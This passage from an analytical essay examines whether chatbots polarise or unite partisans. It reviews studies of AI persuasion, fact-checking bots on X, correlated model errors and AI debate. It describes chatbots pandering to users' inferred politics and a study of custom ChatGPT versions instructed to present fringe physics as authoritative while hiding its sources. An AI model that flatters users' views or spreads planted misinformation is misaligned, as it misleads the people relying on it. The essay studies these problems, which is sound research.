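Here $x$ is the user's opinion and $c$ is the opinion in the chatbot's reply. Suppose two partisans are at 5 and 95 on a scale from far left to far right. If the chatbot's reply to both is at 45, they move to 13 and 85, and the gap between them shrinks from 90 points to 72. If the chatbot instead panders, replying at 20 to the left-winger and 80 to the right-winger, they still move closer, to 8 and 92. Even a chatbot that agreed completely with each of them would leave the gap at 90. Under this rule, a chatbot can move the two further apart only if its replies are further apart than their opinions.

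That assumption matters because an agreeable chatbot can make people more extreme, as it did in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. An averaging rule can't produce that result, so Burn-Murdoch's analysis can't count as evidence against the first view. He found that chatbots' replies were less extreme than the views of hardline partisans, even when the chatbots knew the user's politics, but he assumed how far those replies would move a person.

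Rosen-Birch makes a related objection to the 20% weight. The study Burn-Murdoch cited for it tested chatbots instructed to persuade people, and ordinary users don't get chatbots with those instructions. Rosen-Birch also doubts that one language model's response to another can stand in for a person's.

In *AI Pandering*, which also used simulated users, chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. This doesn't necessarily contradict Burn-Murdoch, because a chatbot can pander and still be more moderate than its user. If its usual answer is at 45 and it gives a user at 95 an answer of 70, it has moved halfway toward the user but is still 25 points away. Experiments on people would be needed to show whether that user becomes more moderate or feels vindicated.

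### Persuasion without truth

The main objection to the fourth view is that a chatbot can persuade people whether or not it is right. In the debunking experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take, and they chose the side with the evidence. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) also tested a chatbot that argued for conspiracy theories. Belief rose by 13.6 points, about as much as it fell when the chatbot argued against them. Debunking had some advantage, moving 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for arguments in favour of a theory.

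Larger experiments suggest why the advantage is so small. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did.

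Much of the AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

Accuracy mattered less than the number of claims. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. This comparison rests on only 13 averages, and persuaders who make more claims may differ in other ways. But listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

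This changes the meaning of the finding that facts are what persuade people. *Just the Facts* cites a 2025 study led by Hackenburg, which found that the most persuasive instruction for an AI arguing about British politics was to use a lot of facts and evidence. To the listener, a "fact" in these conversations is a specific claim that somebody could check, and few people check while talking. Someone who believes a false theory may therefore be right to change their mind after talking to a chatbot, but still have little protection against the next chatbot that argues for a false theory.

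In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, halving the length of the message did not detectably weaken its effect. Perhaps one well-chosen fact can undermine a conspiracy theory, whereas an opinion about policy rests on many considerations. Or the experiment may have been too small to reliably detect a loss of 4 points, which is what Hackenburg and colleagues saw.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions about policy had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore has little lasting effect on political opinions, good or bad, but these experiments don't cover people who consult a chatbot every day.

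### Whether this is agreement

Two people who reach the same opinion after consulting the same chatbot may have weighed its reasons, or they may have deferred to it. *Just the Facts* offers some evidence that people weigh the reasons. The chatbot had little effect when it gave no reasons, and when people who had changed their minds explained why, they overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. Far fewer mentioned the chatbot's trustworthiness or expertise.

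But someone persuaded by reasons should move less when the reasons are bad. In He and colleagues' experiments, people lowered their trust in true headlines after a wrong verdict about as much as they raised it after a right one. They probably thought about what the chatbot told them, but they relied on it for the premises. They were partly deferring to the chatbot, which works only as long as its premises are sound.

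The two people have also each talked to a machine instead of arguing with each other, and neither has learned why the other disagreed or what the other knew. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* reports a milder version of this problem. In two experiments on simulated social media, AI summaries improved people's comments, but people engaged less with the conversation and their comments came to resemble the summaries.

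Matthews, though hopeful about chatbots, points out that network television also brought Americans together around a "limited and slanted consensus". Viewers agreed partly because they seldom heard from people who disagreed. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble.

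How people come to agree matters less when the question has a right answer and they find it. If two people stop believing that vaccines cause autism, that is a gain even if neither can explain the research. But experts can't settle how many immigrants a country should admit, and a position isn't correct because it lies in the middle. The middle also varies between chatbots. If Grok's answer to such a question were at 60 on Burn-Murdoch's kind of scale and ChatGPT's at 40, two moderates who started at 50 and each consulted a different one would move apart, to 52 and 48.

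## Do the two sides get the same answer, and what is agreement between machines worth?

Chatbots can bring two opponents closer, as the first view holds, only if they tell both roughly the same thing. The fourth view, that chatbots entrench opponents, requires each opponent to get a different answer. The second view also needs contradictory answers, because onlookers have little reason to doubt specialists when all the screenshots match. The third view can be right either way.

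Opponents can get different answers because they use different chatbots, or because one chatbot answers them differently.

### Two fact-checkers on X

For much of 2025, X users who doubted a post could reply to it and ask Grok or the account of Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether it was true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers all 1,671,841 such requests made in English from February to September. They made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

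Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to a summary that Rand posted. On posts that both bots rated, their ratings matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one bot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, their ratings differed less sharply.

A Republican with Grok and a Democrat with Perplexity would therefore get opposite verdicts on about one post in seven. Some of these contradictions probably have little to do with the bots, because users asked at different times and in different words, and either can change a chatbot's answer.

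On a sample of 100 posts, human fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%, both significantly less. But when Renault and colleagues sent the posts to Grok 4 through xAI's developer interface instead of the bot, agreement rose to 64%, so the model could do about as well as a second human. The bots also missed some fairly clear cases. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, notes that they rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading.

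The first view is right only if the bots sometimes contradict each other and each bot favours its own users. Grok's ratings count against the second condition. Users from both parties were more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate, so Republicans who preferred Grok were not using a bot that favoured their side.

The two sides might choose different chatbots if chatbots advertised their politics. In an experiment by He and colleagues, people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checking chatbot. Most liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning one, while most conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In about 61% of random pairings of a liberal and a conservative from the experiment, the two would have chosen different chatbots.

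### The same verdict under a different name

Two people can also react differently to the same verdict because of which AI gave it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants learned that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Summarizing the study, Rand called this the first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees".

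DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how a partisan reputation affects a chatbot's influence. Their 2,144 American participants each held a common economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the view that most academic economists hold, over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

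Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with one. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1% with the warning. Democrats and Republicans reacted about equally. Participants who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more. Walton might have welcomed this if the accusation of bias had been a good reason to doubt what ChatGPT said about taxes.

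The chatbot kept most of its influence despite the warning. He and colleagues had found even less resistance to chatbots with the other side's politics, perhaps because nobody told the participants that the bias was aimed at them. People who distrust human fact-checkers may trust unbranded AI more. An experiment described by the LSE USAPP blog (2025) found that fact-checks worked on Republicans, especially when AI did the checking. The fourth view relies on this kind of trust, and chatbots could lose it if politicians keep accusing them of taking sides.

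### One chatbot, two users

Opponents who use the same chatbot may still get different answers, because it can infer their politics from the conversation. *AI Pandering*, by James Bisbee and three colleagues at Vanderbilt University, tested this with simulated users. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek played five personas, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. Each persona talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, elections and vaccines in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone.

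The personas never named their ideology, but it was clear from their arguments. On elections, the right-wing activist said the system was vulnerable to manipulation, while the mainstream liberal said that many election-integrity laws suppress votes. Each persona tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation with one code word if the chatbot seemed convinced and another if the case seemed hopeless.

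The audit's main finding was that chatbots moved toward the persona's view in 60% to 90% of conversations. That figure overstates the problem because many of the views were easy to share. The mainstream conservative persona argued that elections should be secure and transparent, and the mainstream liberal persona argued that American elections are overwhelmingly secure. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself or saying anything false.

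The questions at the end of each session are a better test, because Bisbee and colleagues worded them identically for every persona. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" more than 85% of the time for centrist and liberal personas, but only 60% to 70% of the time for the right-wing activist. Its other answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before adding that investigations had found no evidence. Grok's answers varied in the same direction, but less.

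The personas made little difference on vaccines and the climate. Both chatbots nearly always denied that vaccines do more harm than good and attributed global warming to human activity. When Bisbee and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100, Grok's averages varied with the persona, but for all five personas they stayed above 90 for man-made warming, above 95 for vaccines not causing autism, and above 75 for the security of the 2020 elections. On these questions, people on opposite sides would have heard the same conclusion with different degrees of certainty.

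Recommendations of news sources differed much more. Both chatbots steered conservatives toward conservative outlets and liberals toward liberal ones. Grok suggested Fox News to a wide range of personas and reserved left-leaning outlets for liberal ones, whereas ChatGPT recommended liberal and centrist outlets more widely. This pandering could do more harm than a hedged answer, because users who check a chatbot's claims may do so in the outlets it recommended.

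Bisbee and colleagues consider their estimates a ceiling, since real users express their politics less clearly and less consistently than the personas did.

Answers diverge further when users announce their politics and ask for opinions. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that tend to divide Democrats and Republicans, sometimes adding a short introduction such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view".

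| Who was asking | Share of questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' views (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The progressive introduction changed the models' answers less, partly because they already leaned left and had less room to shift that way. Another reason, Törnberg and Schimmel suggest, is that the models may have treated the anonymous questioner as a left-leaning academic. When asked what that person wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time.

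Chatbots also accommodate some users' politics more than others'. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which used 7,500 conversations designed to resemble ordinary use, found that Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. So a liberal and a conservative who both used Grok would get different answers, and only the conservative would hear much agreement.

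### Pandering and moderation at the same time

Chatbots can pander and still draw partisans toward the centre, as Burn-Murdoch found they do, because a reply can lean toward the user's opinion and still be more moderate than it. But the replies two opponents get can still be far apart. If a chatbot moves a fraction $s$ of the way from its usual answer toward each user's opinion, the gap between its replies is $s$ times the gap between the two opinions. With $s$ at one half and users at 5 and 95 on a scale from far left to far right, the replies are 45 points apart, even though both can be more moderate than the users.

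The effect of a reply depends on which parts each side uses. ChatGPT's hedged answer about illegal voting mentioned both the "concerns" and the lack of evidence for them, and a partisan could easily quote only the concerns.

Users who know about pandering are only partly protected from it. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI adviser whose objective is both to be accurate and to please the user. Users who expect pandering can discount the political slant, but they still learn less than they would from an impartial adviser, because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who underestimate the pandering mistake what the adviser says to please them for information about the facts.

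The fourth view therefore fits best on questions of fact where the evidence is strong and well known. The first fits better on questions of opinion and on disputed facts where a chatbot can hedge.

### What a second chatbot adds

People naturally treat a second chatbot's agreement as confirmation. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and asks a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If it answers "true", Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 4, as it did for Anna, and the probability rises to 80%. Now suppose a second chatbot is equally reliable and its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If it also answers "true", the odds multiply by 4 again, to 16 to 1, which is a probability of about 94%.

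Now suppose the second chatbot copies the first 60% of the time and answers independently otherwise. Once the first has said "true", the probability that the second says so too is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.92 \quad \text{if the claim is true}$$

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.68 \quad \text{if the claim is false}$$

The second answer multiplies the odds by only 0.92/0.68, or about 1.35. That brings them to 5.4 to 1, a probability of about 84%, so the second chatbot adds 4 percentage points instead of 14.

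Copying doesn't weaken the evidence from disagreement in the same way. If the second chatbot says "false", it can't have copied the first, so its answer counts in full and returns the probability to 50%. A person who consults two similar chatbots should therefore learn much more from disagreement than from agreement.

We can't judge how much two chatbots' agreement is worth from how often they contradict each other. The pair in this example would contradict each other on about 13% of questions, but so would two independent chatbots that were each right 93% of the time. The independent pair's agreement would be far better evidence. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell the two cases apart.

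### How often models make the same mistakes

Chatbots learn from much of the same text and may look up the same pages. Mantzarlis found that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, although Musk has disparaged both. If another company's chatbot relied on the same two sources, it would repeat the same errors.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Since each question had three wrong answers, random errors would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models made matching errors more often, even when different companies had built them, so better models may not provide more independent opinions.

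Kim and colleagues' 60% is not a copying rate like the one in the example, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. To know what agreement is worth, one also needs to know how often the second model fails where the first one does. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this by having 15 models judge whether claims were true. If one model in a pair wrongly accepts a fraction $a$ of the false claims, the other accepts a fraction $b$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the fraction that both accept is

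$$ab + \rho\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were unrelated. Gorbett and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.25 in models' written answers, which would raise that figure to 8%. Some pairs did much worse, and up to 37% of the claims they both accepted were false.

Choosing a second model from a different family helped surprisingly little, and the models' accuracy mattered more. In one analysis, which used the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, switching families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in a second version of the analysis it rose slightly.

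Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked what a whole panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which goes into a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $k$ correlated ones are worth:

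$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

The nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than the panel's majority answers overall, which were right only 72% of the time. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people interpret differently, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

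These correlations can be used as the copying rates in the earlier example, because for two equally accurate chatbots the copying rate equals the correlation between their errors. The table assumes that the chatbots' errors overlap equally on true and false claims.

| Correlation between two chatbots' errors | Probability of a 50–50 claim after both say "true" |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 94% |
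| 0.25 (average in Gorbett and colleagues) | 89% |
| 0.39 (average in Kohli) | 87% |
| 0.6 (the copying example) | 84% |
| 1 (a perfect copy) | 80% |

By these averages, a second chatbot adds roughly half to two thirds of what an independent one would. That is still useful, but a second chatbot can add much less on questions that involve a common misconception. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the majority was wrong, at least one of the outvoted models was usually right.

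Asking one chatbot repeatedly provides even weaker confirmation. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that students had put to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 50 times each. Even when at least 80% of its answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones do far better on such questions. But someone who gets the same answer from a chatbot five times has still learned mostly that the chatbot is consistent.

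### Getting a more independent opinion

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this method exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because models that are right also accept one claim and reject the other.

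Comparing chatbots with opposite political slants also provides a limited check on their answers. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot give the same verdict, political slant is an unlikely explanation, but both may still have drawn on the same mistaken article.

A source that learns about the world in a different way helps more. ChatGPT and Grok agreed that Newsom's photographs came from Afghanistan, and a reverse image search and a newspaper's publication date showed that they were wrong. On X, Community Notes offer a second opinion from people, whose mistakes probably overlap less with a chatbot's. But people have proposed fewer notes since Grok arrived on the platform, although Renault and colleagues don't claim that Grok caused the decline. AI systems have also begun writing notes. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that they wrote an average of 11% of the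 notes rated helpful in December 2025 and about 18% in the first weeks of January. When a Community Note agrees with Grok, a reader increasingly has to ask whether a person wrote it.

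## Can an onlooker tell which of two conflicting AI answers is right?

When two chatbots contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If onlookers can usually work out which, the conflict does little harm. They would have no reason to develop the doubts about specialist knowledge described in the second view. Someone whose chatbot had flattered them could discover this by reading their opponent's answer, so the entrenchment described in the first view might not last. The fourth view also depends on people being able to tell which answer is right, since otherwise a false answer can bring two people together as easily as a true one.

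Philosophers have studied this problem with human experts. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman calls it the novice/2-expert problem. Two experts tell a novice opposite things. She has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to judge between them, and she can't become an expert before she has to decide. Goldman argues that she may still have reasons of her own for thinking one expert's case is better, even if she lacks the experts' reasons. He is replying to Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in an expert as blind. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is.

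Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

1. The arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other expert.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. The opinions of people qualified to judge experts, which include formal credentials.
4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

He thought these sometimes give the novice good grounds for choosing, but often don't. Chatbots make some of them easier to use and others nearly worthless.

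### Agreement and credentials

Goldman warns against simply counting experts. A guru may have a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, and their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. In general, if expert X has already endorsed a claim, expert Y's agreement is further evidence only if

$$P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees, claim true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ agrees, claim false})$$

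A blind follower will agree with her guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. One reason to agree with him is that a follower may have chosen her guru carefully, in which case her choice is slight evidence that the guru is right.

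When chatbots make some of the same errors, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among a guru's followers, but weaker than agreement among independent experts. A third chatbot's vote therefore helps an onlooker, but less than it seems. Counting specialists is usually better. If two chatbots disagree about whether vaccines cause autism, an onlooker can ignore both and look up what medical organisations say. This works well for settled science, but not for a photograph posted two hours ago, because no specialist has examined it yet.

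Credentials help us judge people because a university or a licensing board has checked what they know. A chatbot's closest equivalent is its brand name, and the name on a screenshot doesn't show how someone has set the chatbot up. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) showed how little work it takes to exploit this gap. They chose ten papers on each of two physics topics from viXra, an online archive of work that mainstream physicists mostly reject, and uploaded them to custom versions of ChatGPT without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1. They told each version to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and the instructions took a few more.

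One topic was the fine structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't yet derive from any deeper theory. When asked whether it can be derived from the most efficient ways of packing objects together, ordinary ChatGPT answered that the idea has no theoretical basis, while the altered version answered that the constant can be derived this way. Two physicists on the team rated the ordinary answer 7 and 8 out of 10, and both rated the altered version's answer 0.

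An onlooker comparing screenshots would see two fluent answers, both from ChatGPT. Collins and colleagues believe the altered version would convince non-specialists, which is plausible, but they didn't test it on any. A suspicious onlooker could easily check by asking ordinary ChatGPT the same question.

### Track records

Goldman suggests that a track record may be the novice's best evidence. Even if only experts can answer the questions in a field, he argues, a novice can sometimes check which expert got them right, because a question that is hard now can be easy later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe that day will know. Someone whose predictions of this kind keep coming true must know something that other people don't, and so must a mechanic whose repairs work.

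In one respect, a chatbot's track record is easier to check than a human expert's. Goldman points out that a juror can't leave the courtroom to research an expert witness's record. But anyone can put thousands of questions with known answers to a chatbot, and testing firms publish the results of such tests.

One such firm, Artificial Analysis, runs a test of factual recall. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra got more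 of the facts right than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2.

For someone looking at a definite answer in a screenshot, neither the guessing rate nor the number of facts a model knows is quite the right figure. They need to know how often the model is right when it does give an answer. This can be estimated for two models, because Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, in which wrong answers count against right ones. Leaving partial answers aside:

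| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right when it gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but a definite answer from Gemini 4 Carbon was more likely to be correct. Both would do better on everyday questions, because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy from its test.

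Even the figures in the last column are a poor guide to a particular disputed claim, mainly because people only have to choose between chatbots when the chatbots disagree. The arithmetic is the same as for the doctor and the well-read patient. If one chatbot is right about 90% of the time and another about 80%, with unrelated errors, the better one is right in only about 69% of their disagreements. Most of its correct answers are to questions that both get right, so they never lead to a dispute.

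An average also hides differences between subjects. The test covers areas such as law, health and software engineering, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* recommends choosing a model for the task at hand instead of by its general performance. A test of recall is an even weaker guide to how well a chatbot can trace a new photograph, because that depends on searching. The test also doesn't measure how a chatbot behaves after a user has spent an hour arguing for one answer.

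Track records also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A screenshot may show only "ChatGPT", and the person who posted it may not know which model wrote the answer.

Finally, the novice has to decide whose measurements to believe. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed its own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. That is far below 51%, but the two companies presumably measured different things, and both figures may be accurate. Even so, ChatGPT's defenders and opponents can each quote the figure that supports their side.

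### Interests and biases

Goldman thinks it reasonable to trust an expert who has no reason to mislead over one who does. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by nonprofit organisations. Finding out who paid is also easier than judging the science. Choosing between experts is harder when both have something to gain, as they often do.

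It is easy to find signs that a chatbot is biased in any direction. In the economics experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, warning participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive. The experiment shows how far such signs can mislead, because all the participants talked to the same model with the same instructions, and only the warning differed. Republicans read that ChatGPT leaned left, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Biden. Democrats read that it leaned right, and that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

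The statements about Altman and the photographs shown with them were true. But the same chatbot can't lean both left and right overall, so at least one group got a misleading impression. Both groups still became harder to persuade. A warning like this works by changing what people believe about the chatbot, so it doesn't have to be accurate. Here, the warnings led more people to keep a mistaken belief about economics and made people less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

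Removing the material about Altman made little difference, and the claim about slanted training data still reduced persuasion by 23%. Another group got a more careful warning, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts and called them "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". This warning, which applied to every chatbot instead of naming people's political opponents as the other had, had no detectable effect.

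In this experiment, ChatGPT's answers always agreed with the economists. A warning might also protect people from a chatbot's false claims. But if the warning makes both true and false answers less persuasive, it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. The skepticism effect among jurors has the same drawback.

Onlookers would learn more from evidence of bias in the particular answer than from Altman's donations. If a screenshot shows that the user asked for "the best reasons why my brother is wrong", that request is enough to explain why the reply is one-sided. If the screenshot leaves out the prompt, an onlooker can ask to see it. Someone who refuses may only be protecting their privacy, but the answer deserves less weight until they share the prompt.

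### Judging the arguments

The remaining evidence is the arguments themselves, which Goldman thinks a novice can learn from in two ways. She can sometimes judge an argument directly, by checking its premises and whether they support the conclusion. Often she can't, because judging the premises takes expertise, but she can still watch how the experts argue. If one of them answers every objection and the other answers none, this is some sign that the first has greater expertise. Goldman thinks quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more.

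Chatbots make it very easy to sound like an expert. A person usually needs years of study to have a ready answer to every objection in a technical field, but a chatbot can produce a fluent one in seconds, whether or not it is correct. When both sides use a chatbot, neither needs to run out of replies, so an onlooker who wants to learn from the exchange has to judge what the replies say.

Experiments on AI debate show how well people can tell which of two conflicting AI answers is right. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Researchers compare this with AI consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, right or wrong. They mainly want to find ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but the judge is in much the same position as Goldman's novice.

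Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong views on COVID-19. Half held mainstream beliefs and half were skeptical of those beliefs. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. After recording their own verdict, they either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate the claim for three rounds or discussed it for three rounds with a single copy, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The judges could question the AI systems, which had relevant sources to cite. Both the mainstream and skeptical groups completed sessions of each kind.

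| Judges | Correct before and after AI debate | Correct before and after AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 percentage points. This is encouraging, because people with strong opinions might have listened only to the debater on their own side. But among the skeptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was small enough that it could be due to chance.

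When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of the judges who had started with the right answer still held it at the end. Consultants who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, changing the minds of 75% of the judges who had started out wrong. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right after a debate than after a consultancy.

These results don't show that hearing two chatbots argue is better than asking one good one. The consultant was right only about half the time, by design, and most current chatbots do much better than that on well-studied questions. In the published results, judges ended up right in about 84% of the sessions where the consultant was right and about 37% of those where it was wrong. As a rough estimate, if judges had reacted the same way to a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time, they would have reached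 the right answer more often than they did with the debate. So a debate is most useful when a single chatbot's answer is unreliable, and on easy questions it may mostly expose people to the wrong answer.

Rahman and colleagues also didn't instruct one debater to use tricks that the other lacked. In an online argument, anyone can ask a chatbot to make their case sound more impressive. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what this does to judges, in a study that they had registered in advance. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had access to the same facts and had instructions not to invent any. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches, sometimes the truthful side's and sometimes the other's, in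 one of four ways:

- Anchoring: changing where information appeared, so that an early impression would colour what came later.
- Jargon: using technical or legal language that added no substance.
- Fallacies: including faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options, in the hope that readers would overlook it.
- Verbosity: making the speeches longer, with one extra supporting reason.

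The study analysed verdicts from 369 of a planned 400 participants, each of whom read one debate. Rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. This shift is measured from a neutral starting point, so moving the tricks from one side to the other would change verdicts by about 17 points. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, and the study can't show whether one trick works better than another.

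Speaking order seemed to matter too. Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder mysteries.

Only 88 participants, about 30% of those who read a rewritten debate, correctly identified the side that contained the tricks. They chose that side less often than other participants (48% against 63%), which suggests that noticing a trick helps people resist it. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

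The shift is probably larger than a typical attempt would achieve, because Liu and colleagues first tested the rewritten debates on six AI models and kept only those that swayed at least one model toward the side with the tricks and none away from it. On the other hand, nobody tailored the speeches to the reader, as a chatbot that knows its user could.

The two experiments suggest that people can learn something from watching AI systems argue, but that presentation can shift their verdicts about as much as debate improved them. The figures come from different tasks, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give a net effect. The effects of presentation might also cancel out if both sides' chatbots were equally long-winded. The danger is greatest when only one person has asked for a more impressive answer, and that person may be wrong.

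The judges in the COVID-19 experiment could also question the debaters, whose arguments drew on published research. Readers of the detective debates had neither advantage, and they were right about half the time, hardly better than guessing. Someone who sees two screenshots usually has even less to go on, because neither answer was written in reply to the other.

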